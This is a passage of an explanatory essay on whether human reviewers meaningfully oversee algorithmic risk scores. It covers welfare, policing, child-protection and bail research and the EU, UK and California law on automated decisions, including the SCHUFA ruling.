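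Imagine that our benefit agency receives 10,000 claims. Officers carefully review 9,500, and the software automatically refuses the 500 with the highest scores. The agency can truthfully say that people decide 95% of its cases. Suppose, though, that 1,000 claimants have foreign documents, which raise their scores, and that 400 of them are among the 500 refused. Then 40% of claimants with foreign documents get no human decision, compared with about 1% of everyone else. An inspector who sat with the officers for a week would see only good work, because the claims refused by the software never reach them.

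Binns and Veale also ask which step in such a process is the decision. If the process has only one step, the decision is made when somebody signs the letter. In the shortlist example, the ranking was the last step for 1,950 people, and no one signed anything until the recruiter had finished with the other 50. The EU's highest court has faced a version of this question over SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use.

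Sending a case to a person can leave the claimant worse off. If an agency pays most claims automatically and investigates the rest, the people it investigates face delay, demands for documents and some risk of a mistaken refusal. Suppose two towns each have 2,000 claimants, and 5% of the claimants in each are committing fraud. A skewed score sends 1,000 people from the first town to investigators but 100 from the second. If the selection within each town is no better than random and the investigators never miss a fraud, they will find about 50 cases in the first town and about five in the second.

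All 55 of those findings are correct. But the agency has investigated 950 honest people in the first town, compared with 95 in the second, and has missed 95 frauds in the second town. If an analyst then trains a new model on the agency's recorded frauds and treats everyone else as honest, the first town will appear to have ten times as much fraud. To uncover the problem, the agency would have to investigate some randomly chosen claimants in both towns, because reviewing the investigators' decisions again would not reveal it.

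### When a lead becomes evidence

An early score can also affect the evidence that people rely on later. Police use facial recognition to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of photographs, such as mugshots or driving licence photos. The software gives each photograph a similarity score and returns the closest faces. Police forces commonly label the result an investigative lead, which means officers may follow it up but may not treat it as grounds for an arrest.

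There are good reasons to use the software this way. A detective with a clear picture of a thief but no name, fingerprint or number plate may have nowhere else to start, and a search can reduce millions of people to a handful in seconds. It may also point to the real offender when suspicion has fallen on somebody else. Detectives have always followed up unreliable tips, and a wrong one does little harm if they check it and drop it. But these reasons hold only if the check is independent of the match, and the usual next step often relies on the match itself.

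Consider a theft from a shop, recorded on a security camera.

1. **The match.** An analyst runs a frame from the video against ten million licence photographs. The thief may not be in the database, but the software can still return the most similar faces it finds. The analyst picks one, and the detective now has a suspect.
2. **The line-up.** The detective shows a witness six photographs, one of the suspect and five of people known to be innocent. The witness picks the suspect.
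3. **The warrant.** The detective tells a judge that a witness has identified the suspect. If the application leaves out the search, or mentions it only in passing, the judge has no reason to doubt the witness.
4. **The arrest.** Officers carry out the warrant. They can say that nobody has arrested the suspect on the strength of a computer match alone.

The line-up is the weak point because the suspect is there for looking like the thief, out of ten million people. If he is innocent, the resemblance that produced the software's match can also mislead the witness. Normally, a witness who picks out a suspect adds real evidence, because an innocent suspect has no special resemblance to the culprit.

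Suppose the analyst's match is right in 40 of 100 cases, and witnesses who see the real thief's photograph pick it 80% of the time, which gives 32 correct identifications. If witnesses picked an innocent suspect only 10% of the time, they would add six wrong identifications, and 84% of the people they picked would be guilty. But if the innocent suspects are lookalikes and witnesses pick them 60% of the time, there are 36 wrong identifications, and an identification raises the chance of guilt only from 40% to 47%. The detective and the judge may reasonably think it has risen to 84%.

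The problem is worse if the witness never saw the theft. A security guard who has only watched the video is comparing the same picture with the same face as the software did, so the detective gets only a second opinion on the resemblance. The same is true when a second officer checks the match. European law calls for two people to verify some biometric matches, which should catch careless ones, but two careful people can still both mistake a good likeness for the same person.

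Evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face is far more informative. Suppose phone records would place 80% of guilty suspects near the shop at the time of the theft, but only 2% of innocent ones, since a lookalike from a database of millions could live anywhere. Among the same 100 cases, the records would place 32 guilty people and about one innocent person near the shop, so 96% of the people placed there would be guilty. A detective could also look for the stolen goods, or ask where the suspect was that day before applying for a warrant.

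Wanted posters have always had this flaw too. A neighbour who names someone from a poster has also chosen him for his looks, and a witness may repeat her mistake. But the neighbour knows far fewer people than a database holds. If one innocent person in a million resembles the thief closely enough to fool a witness, the chance that one of the neighbour's 500 acquaintances does is about one in 2,000. A database of ten million would contain about ten such people, and the software is designed to find them.

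## Does a human reviewer make the decisions better?

A reviewer who sees a case in time and is free to disagree with the score may still make the decision worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores in criminal courts. They ask separately how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens when a judge sees the prediction. A tool could predict better than every judge and still have no effect on their decisions if they ignore it.

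In one framework, a model predicts from recorded facts about a defendant, such as age and past arrests. A judge sees those facts and also unrecorded ones, such as the defendant's remorse. But noise, such as her own tiredness or the defendant's manner, can mislead her. She can outperform the model if the unrecorded facts help her more than the noise misleads her.

This is harder than it sounds. Suppose the benefit agency's model gives the right recommendation on 850 of 1,000 claims, and an officer overrides it on 100. If she picks those 100 at random, she will correct 15 mistakes and make 85 new ones, so the total rises from 150 to 220. To break even, she has to be right in half of her overrides, which means finding the model's mistakes at more than three times the rate of chance. If the model were right 95% of the time, she would have to find them at ten times the rate of chance. (This counts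 both kinds of error as equally bad.)

### When the score was wrong

Allegheny County's foster-care prediction tool accidentally gave child-protection workers wrong scores, which nobody would do deliberately to see whether the workers noticed. Since August 2016, hotline workers have used the tool to help decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. It predicts whether a child will be placed in foster care and whether someone will report the child again. It turns each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's foster-care score is 18 or more, the tool flags the report for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

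Some of the early scores were wrong, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of facts about the family. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Workers were about as likely to investigate a report that should have had the mandatory flag whatever score they saw, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

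Besides the tool's score, the workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and workers who had used it from their first day might not do as well.

A worker who never looked at the score would also have avoided its mistakes, so these results alone don't show that anyone was checking it. But the same researchers returned to the glitch in a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, and found that the tool did change what workers did. Once they had the tool, workers investigated 77% of the reports that it should have flagged, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. They seem to have used the score without depending on it.

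The later paper compared 23,626 reports, controlling for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as for reports with the same correct score and no error. These investigations were more likely to end with the county offering the family services or reopening an old case, so they seem to have been justified. However, the glitch did not affect families at random. Those it affected may have been at greater risk than their correct scores suggested, in which case the workers were responding to that risk rather than to the error.

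The workers may have been worse at resisting mistaken flags. In the first study, they investigated 66% of all flagged reports but 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake, which the researchers took as a sign that workers noticed the mistakes. The second study compared wrongly flagged reports with similar ones that had no flag. Workers appeared to investigate more of the wrongly flagged reports, and those investigations less often led to help for the family. Both findings can be true if workers recognized some wrong flags and followed others. The study had only 41 wrongly flagged reports, too few to be sure, but following the flags would make sense because workers had to ask a supervisor before closing a flagged report.

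The workers also kept the tool from widening the racial gap in investigations. If the county had investigated only the highest-scoring reports, it would have investigated 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the rest. With workers deciding, the figures were 62% and 53%, the same nine-point gap as before the county adopted the tool. Fogliato and colleagues found that the gap was smaller with workers deciding because they considered other facts, not because they treated the same score differently depending on the child's race.

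### Explaining the score away

Officials in Douglas County, Colorado, ran a randomised trial in which some teams of caseworkers could see a risk score and others could not. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of 41 team meetings about 207 reports. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. Those with the tool discussed the report before opening the score, which again ran from 1 to 20. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of being removed from their home within two years, and those who scored 20 had a 35% chance.

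Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own view, and the researchers never saw anyone question one. They dismissed scores in the middle of the range, which one caseworker called "useless". They gave more attention to very high and very low scores, but when one contradicted a team's view, the team usually looked for reasons the tool was wrong. Caseworkers said it put too much weight on a family's history or a parent's drinking. They also said, correctly, that it didn't take the current report into account, since it used only past records. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the problems were old and the agency had already investigated them.

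High scores changed only two decisions, both in favour of looking into the family further. The researchers found no statistically significant link between scores and decisions.

These caseworkers were not showing automation bias. Their objections may have been right in many cases, since they knew about custody disputes, recent crises and which informants to trust. But a team that looks for flaws only in scores it disagrees with will find them whether or not the scores are wrong. The transcripts don't record what later happened to the children, so they can't show how often the teams were right.

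The Allegheny tool influenced decisions more than the Douglas County tool did. One possible reason is that its highest scores came with an instruction, whereas Douglas County told caseworkers that a score did not require any particular action.

### From a risk score to a recommended action

Courts provide better evidence on what an instruction adds to a score. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, and on what conditions. In many courts, the judge receives risk scores and a recommended action. The recommendation comes from a decision matrix, which lists an action for each combination of scores.

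*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the system in a large mid-Atlantic city. The system adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age and past arrests, then converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest.

| Scores | Recommended action | Share of cases |
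|---|---|---|
| Lowest on both | Release without conditions | 25% |
| Moderate | Release with check-ins by phone | 11% |
| Moderate | Release with check-ins in person | 48% |
| 6 for a new arrest, whatever the other score | Detain | 16% |

Under the matrix, for example, a defendant with a 5 for missing court and a 4 for a new arrest gets a recommendation of release with in-person check-ins. Anyone with a 6 for a new arrest gets a recommendation of detention, even if the charge is only a misdemeanour. Officials settled these decision rules long before the defendants were arrested. They could have recommended detention for a 5 as well, or check-ins for a 6, without changing anyone's score.

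Kentucky used a simpler rule, which McKay (2025) sets out in full in *Who decides?*. A defendant scores 13, which counts as moderate risk, if he has another case pending (7 points), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2), a history of drug or alcohol abuse (2), no verified means of support (1) and a missed hearing for a traffic offence (1). If he also has a felony conviction, he scores 14, which counts as high risk.

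In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without asking for money. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, although judges had been granting such releases in only 32%. Albright (2025) calculates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the state would have matched judges' existing practice by recommending release only for scores below 4. It instead recommended release for scores below 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail.

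### Information or cover?

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used this law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. Kentucky calculated risk the same way before and after June 2011, and judges could already ask for a defendant's risk level. If a recommendation matters only because it conveys information, the new law should not have changed judges' decisions.

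She studied about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. Release without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which she estimates they already did in about 80% of cases. After accounting for this requirement, she estimates that the recommendation alone raised release without money bail by 30% to 40% among defendants close to the cut-off.

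She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges can see without software that such people are low-risk, yet release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright thinks the reason is that judges want to avoid blame. As McKay explains, a judge's mistake becomes visible only if she releases someone who then commits a crime or misses court. If she jails someone who would have done neither, nobody can prove it. A recommendation to release protects her, because the legislature shares the blame if the release goes wrong.

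*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines judges in competitive elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal afterwards. The number of defendants who missed court or were arrested again changed little, so public scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more often without making their decisions more accurate.

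A reviewer may agree with a recommendation because it protects them from blame, rather than because they find the evidence convincing. In Kentucky, this helped the state achieve its goal. Whether it improved the decisions depends partly on how bad it is to jail someone who would have come back to court.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

To find out whether an override was right, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it, but the decision itself often makes that impossible to observe. Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants. A judge releases 80 of them, and 12 of those miss court or get arrested again. She jails the other 20. The algorithm's failure rate is 12% if none of those 20 would have missed court or been arrested again, and 32% if all of them would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

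Any claim that an algorithm could outperform judges depends on solving this problem. The best-known claim comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. According to Albright, the study found that letting a predictive algorithm make bail decisions could reduce the jail population by 42% with no rise in crime. But this was a simulation in which judges could not override the algorithm. Fogliato and colleagues note that courts that introduced risk scores have rarely seen large, lasting reductions in jailing, and that researchers mostly attribute this to wide variation in how far judges comply.

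Angelova and colleagues estimate the missing outcomes by using the fact that their city assigns defendants to judges close to randomly, so all the judges see similar people but some release more of them than others. Say that among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 70% see 10% of them misbehave, judges who release 80% see 12%, and judges who release 90% see 14%. Extending the line suggests that 16% would misbehave if a judge released everyone below that score, which is what an algorithm with its threshold at that score would do. Its estimated failure rate is therefore 16%.

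The researchers repeat this for many thresholds so that they can compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. The release rates need to match because a judge who jails more people will see less misconduct even if she is bad at predicting it.

The method works only if the line continues as expected. If the researchers had instead assumed the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges do worse than the algorithm.

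### How many judges beat the algorithm?

The city's data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. On average, their overrides increased the rate at which defendants missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with letting the algorithm choose the same share of people to release.

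About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. But the remaining 10% beat the algorithm, so a person and an algorithm together can do better than the algorithm alone.

The successful judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, for similar defendants. They were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their use of facts that the algorithm did not have seems to have set them apart. In a survey, they put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

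The less successful judges were also easier to distract. After hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, they jailed more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. This is an example of the noise that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe.

The researchers can estimate how many good judges there are much more reliably than they can identify them, so it would be hard to let only the best 10% override the algorithm. Their results also assume that judges aim only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests. That is the aim set by law for bail judges in this city, and the findings hold when the researchers count each kind of misconduct separately.

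An override that looks like a bad prediction may reflect a different aim. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which Virginia judges sentenced young defendants leniently despite their high risk scores. Many people think youth is a good reason for a shorter sentence, though a researcher who counted only reoffending would call the leniency a mistake.

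### A trial that points the other way

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score that predicts missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes from a defendant's age and criminal history. A formula combines these predictions with local priorities to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge saw the score and recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random.

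*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time when the judge couldn't see it and 75.5% when the judge could. But seeing it did not significantly reduce the judge's mistakes. Always following the recommendation would have led to more mistakes than the judge made, mainly by requiring cash from people who would have behaved without it.

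The trial's design gets around the missing outcomes differently. If two groups each have 1,000 defendants, the number in each who would behave if released on a signature, *N*, is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both.

- Without the score, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 600 behave and 150 don't. The mistakes are the 150 bad releases and the *N* − 600 people who had to post cash needlessly, or *N* − 450 in all.
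- With the score, the judge again releases 750, of whom 610 behave and 140 don't. The mistakes come to *N* − 470.

Nobody knows *N*, but in this example the score has prevented 20 mistakes whatever *N* is. In the actual trial the difference was close to zero. An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men.

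The two sets of findings conflict on whether the algorithm would do better alone.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891 |
| Who sees the score | Every judge, in every case | The judge, in a random half of cases |
| Comparison | Misconduct when judge and algorithm release equal shares | Total mistakes when the algorithm uses its own threshold |
| Algorithm alone | Better than 90% of judges' overrides | Worse than the judge |

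The thresholds probably explain part of the conflict. Angelova and colleagues make the algorithm release as many people as the judge does, so they test which of them ranks defendants better by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the recommendations as Dane County wrote them. These called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. An algorithm can rank people better than a judge and still make more mistakes if its threshold is too low. A reviewer who isn't especially good at predicting risk could then improve the decisions just by being less strict.

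The tools, courts and judges also differed, and the Dane County data were interim, so the threshold may not be the only explanation. In the wider research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons between algorithms and judges give mixed results, and that giving judges risk scores has so far had at most modest effects on their decisions. The tools' predictions could also be much better. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for pretrial scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

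### Two scores for the same applicant

A model's score for a person depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as which years of data its builders used. Lee and colleagues tested whether such choices affect admissions officers' decisions at a selective American university. They trained two models to predict admission, one on one year of applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they put 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications in 2022, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see.

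When the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the score officers saw had little effect on their decisions.

That result is reassuring but uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so the experiment can't rule out that a luckier score raised someone's chance of admission by a quarter, from about 4% to 5%. It also can't show whether the officers chose well, because a university has no agreed list of the applicants it should have admitted. Officers who ignore arbitrary differences between scores may also be ignoring useful ones.

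### Experiments with known answers

Laboratory experiments can use tasks with known answers, though the people in them usually have less information and less at stake than a judge. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, earlier research shows that people may predict better when they see a machine's prediction, but still do worse than the machine. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. The hotline workers in Allegheny County seem to have done the opposite when scores were too low.

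Seeing a risk assessment can also change how much weight people give to risk compared with other considerations, as Green and Chen found in laboratory work that Lee and colleagues describe. Someone could therefore make more accurate predictions with a score and still reach decisions that fit a policy's aims less well. For instance, an official deciding on a home-improvement loan might think more about default and less about the family's leaking roof.

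Findings from other professions are mostly similar to those about bail judges. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations made worse hires. In another study, AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

### When a reviewer helps

The reviewers who did well usually had information that the model lacked. The hotline workers had the phone call and the correct records. The successful bail judges considered illness and money. In the advising trial at Georgia State University, according to Lee and colleagues, about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions seem to have relied on information the algorithm did not have. By the same reasoning, a benefit officer has a chance of improving on the model if she can telephone the claimant, but she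 can add little except noise if she sees only the fields the model has already used.

Extra information is not enough to improve decisions, however. The less successful judges had the same kind of report as the successful ones, with the same details about each defendant's home, charges and health, but they did not know which details mattered. People normally learn this by finding out when they were wrong, which rarely happens in many of these jobs.

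A judge gets particularly misleading feedback. Suppose she releases 80 people, of whom 12 misbehave, and jails 20, of whom 15 would have behaved. She has made 27 mistakes but will only hear about the 12 releases. She would naturally conclude that she should jail more people, although she is already jailing too many. More years on the bench would only reinforce that conclusion, which may be why the successful judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were no more experienced than the rest.

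None of these studies randomly gave some reviewers better feedback than others, so the evidence that better feedback improves their decisions is indirect. A benefit agency could run that experiment more easily than a court could. It could pay a small random sample of the claims its officers wanted to stop, investigate every claim in the sample, and tell half of the officers how many of the claimants they had suspected were honest.

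## When does the law treat a score as a decision?

Many laws give people extra rights when software makes an important decision about them without proper human involvement. They may be able to demand an explanation or insist that a person review the case. Companies can avoid these duties if the software only advised someone, so whether the rights apply often depends on how each law separates advice from a decision.

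Suppose a credit bureau sells a lender a score for each applicant, along with a recommendation to lend or refuse. A clerk at the lender approves 99% of the recommendations. Under some laws, the decision counts as the clerk's if she gives each application real consideration. Under others, it can count as the bureau's however conscientious she is, depending on how far the score determines the outcome.

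### Article 22 and the token reviewer

France's data protection law of 1978 barred courts from judging a person's behaviour based on automated processing alone, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). An EU directive made this a more general right in 1995, and it has been Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since 2018.

Article 22 applies when three conditions hold: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health or reliability. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

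A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

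The word "solely" seems to let a lender avoid the rule by paying someone to press a button. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Rijo reports that they wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". The Amsterdam court took a similar view of Uber's risk team in Kraków.

Whether the lender's refusals are solely automated depends on how the clerk reviews them, not on the 99% figure alone. If she confirms each recommendation within seconds, the refusals are solely automated despite her signature. If she reads the application and payslips and is free to disagree, they are human decisions, even if she rarely disagrees. An inspector would have to find out what she looks at and what happens when she objects.

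### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA, the German credit agency, predicts whether people will pay what they owe. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in the group have. The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerns a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her.

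She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

The woman complained to the data protection authority of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22. The CJEU ruled in December 2023.

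SCHUFA relied on the ordinary distinction between a prediction and a decision. But the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU found that SCHUFA's calculation met all three conditions. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but the court held that the term is broad enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability. The calculation was profiling, so it was automated. It also affected applicants significantly, because banks relied on it heavily.

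The CJEU looked for automation in the bureau's calculation, in which the clerk plays no part. It considered the lender's conduct only to decide how much the score affected the applicant. A lender would normally cite the clerk's involvement as the reason its decision was not solely automated. Under the court's reasoning, however, the bureau may be subject to Article 22 even if the clerk reads every file, provided she nearly always follows the score.

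The court's main worry was a gap in protection, where an applicant could have a right to an explanation that nobody was both obliged and able to give. If the law treated only the lender as making a decision, the bureau would not have to explain how it calculated the score. The lender would have to explain its own automated decision, but it generally doesn't know how the bureau's model works.

To close this gap, the court held that a bureau's score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The bureau then needs one of the three exceptions, just as a lender would.

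A valid law may be hard to find. The Wiesbaden court thought SCHUFA could rely only on a German law that allows scoring if, among other things, the data are demonstrably relevant and include more than the person's address. But the court seriously doubted that this law was enough, because it regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left the question to the Wiesbaden court, but observed that SCHUFA would be breaking the ban without a valid law.

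Boardman and Lölfing, two lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird, discuss the other exceptions in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. They write that consent is a poor basis because an applicant who refused it would probably lose out, so the choice would not be free. They think someone could still argue that the score is necessary for the loan contract.

Even if a credit bureau accepts the ruling, it can only have someone check the data and correct the score. The lender decides whether to grant the loan, so an applicant may have to persuade both.

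### How much reliance is "strong"?

The CJEU did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it, and an overall agreement rate can mislead. Suppose the clerk handles 1,000 applications and overrides the bureau in ten, each time approving a loan the bureau had recommended refusing.

| Refusals the bureau recommends | Refusals the clerk confirms | Low scorers refused | Overall agreement |
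|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 99% |

In the first row, a low score nearly always leads to a refusal, as in the SCHUFA case. In the second, a low scorer has an even chance of getting a loan, so it is much harder to say that the score determines the outcome. How the clerk treats low scores is what matters to the rejected applicant, and hundreds of easy approvals can hide it.

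Agreement also doesn't prove influence, because the clerk might have refused the same people after reading their payslips. The lender could test this by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases, much as researchers varied the scores that admissions officers saw. Suppose the clerk refuses 190 of 200 low scorers when she sees the recommendation. If she refuses 180 of a similar 200 when she can't see it, the recommendation changes only about ten outcomes. If she refuses 60, it changes about 130. The CJEU had no such evidence and did not discuss the difference between agreement and influence, because it accepted the Wiesbaden court's findings that the banks relied on the scores.

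Boardman and Lölfing object to that premise. In their experience, credit bureaus usually tell lenders in their contracts not to base a decision on the score alone, and if lenders give significant weight to other factors, the score falls outside Article 22. They consider it an overstatement to say the ruling will affect every company that sells predictions.

The ruling depends on the facts. A different credit bureau could show that its clients treat the score as one consideration among several. But a contract clause saying so is weak evidence of how a lender's staff use the score, as the lawsuit over Cigna's promises suggests.

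The ruling also makes a bureau's legal duties depend on how lenders use its scores. Suppose a bureau sends identical scores to two lenders. The first refuses everyone below a cut-off, while the second interviews those applicants and lends to half of them. The bureau has made a decision about the first lender's applicants but perhaps not about the second's. It would therefore have to ask lenders how often they refuse low scorers, or else treat every score as a decision.

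Other companies whose scores determine outcomes could face the same argument. A hiring vendor's "low" label might count as a decision if recruiters almost never open applications with that label. In the Workday case, an American judge let claims against a vendor proceed on a different legal basis, treating the vendor as the employer's agent.

### What the applicant can find out

People subject to an automated decision are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA's answer to the woman in Hesse showed how little a company might think this requires. In February 2025 the CJEU held in case C-203/22, as Rijo summarises it, that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must put that claim to the authority or court concerned, and can't simply refuse to answer.

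That May, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. A general account of how credit scoring works is not much use to a rejected borrower. If she learns that the agency counted an old debt against her, she can check whether the debt was hers and whether she has paid it.

An applicant who wants a credit score explained needs both CJEU rulings, one to stop the bureau from saying that it made no decision and the other to stop it from keeping its method secret. Together they require the bureau, which has the information, to disclose enough of it to explain the score. But if the bureau shows that lenders don't rely strongly on its score, and the lender shows that its clerk really decides, neither has to give this explanation under Article 22.

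### Europe's proposed rewrite

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The current article gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, then lists three exceptions. Under the Commission's wording, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a company instead "may" make such a decision, but only under one of the same three exceptions.

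AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban. Changing "forbidden unless" to "allowed only if" doesn't do that by itself, since both cover the same cases. The CJEU had already held in the SCHUFA case that the existing right works as a ban even if the person affected doesn't invoke it. Wording the rule as a permission may still encourage companies to treat automation as normal.

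The bigger change is to the contract exception. At present, an applicant can argue that an automated refusal was not necessary for a contract, because the lender employs a clerk who could have made the decision. Under the Commission's wording, the exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision. The lender could then remove the clerk and provide a person only when an applicant asked for one.

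EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The proposal would remove one of the legal reasons for lenders to keep staff on these decisions, though some might prefer to keep them anyway.

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, and the European Parliament must both agree to the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. By May, the governments were discussing a new version, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). It restores the phrase "right not to be subject" and repeats the safeguards for people affected under the contract and consent exceptions. But its preamble still seems to keep the Commission's main point,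 that a company may automate a decision that a person could also have made.

If that point survives, the governments will have restored the wording of a right while making it easier to automate loan decisions. The May text was only a draft, and member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Reports of the agreement, such as White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, focus on the definition of personal data, cookies and AI training.

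Parliament has not adopted a position. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its political camps were still far apart in early October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects a position in February, after which negotiations with the Council can begin. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish and the law changes.

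### Britain and California

Britain has already gone further than the Commission proposes. On 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Companies no longer need one of the three exceptions to automate most of their significant decisions, but they must provide safeguards, including information about the decision and a way to contest it before a person. Decisions that use sensitive data remain more tightly restricted.

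Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. So a British court would have to consider both what the clerk does with each file and how much she relies on the bureau's score. A clerk who confirms recommendations within seconds would not be meaningfully involved, but it is harder to say whether one who reads everything and still defers to the score would be.

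A lender that fails the test faces milder consequences in Britain than in the EU, because it can keep refusing people automatically as long as it offers the safeguards. British courts also don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, which the CJEU issued after Brexit, so the position of a British credit bureau is less certain.

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules in July 2025, and companies must comply with the duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

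Each requirement exposes a different kind of nominal reviewer. The lender's clerk fails the first if nobody has told her what a score of 540 means. She fails the second if the screen shows only "lend" or "refuse", and the third if only her manager can depart from the recommendation. If she meets all three, it doesn't matter that she agrees 99% of the time. (California exempts some financial data from its privacy law, so the rules may not reach every real lender, but the same test applies to employers.)

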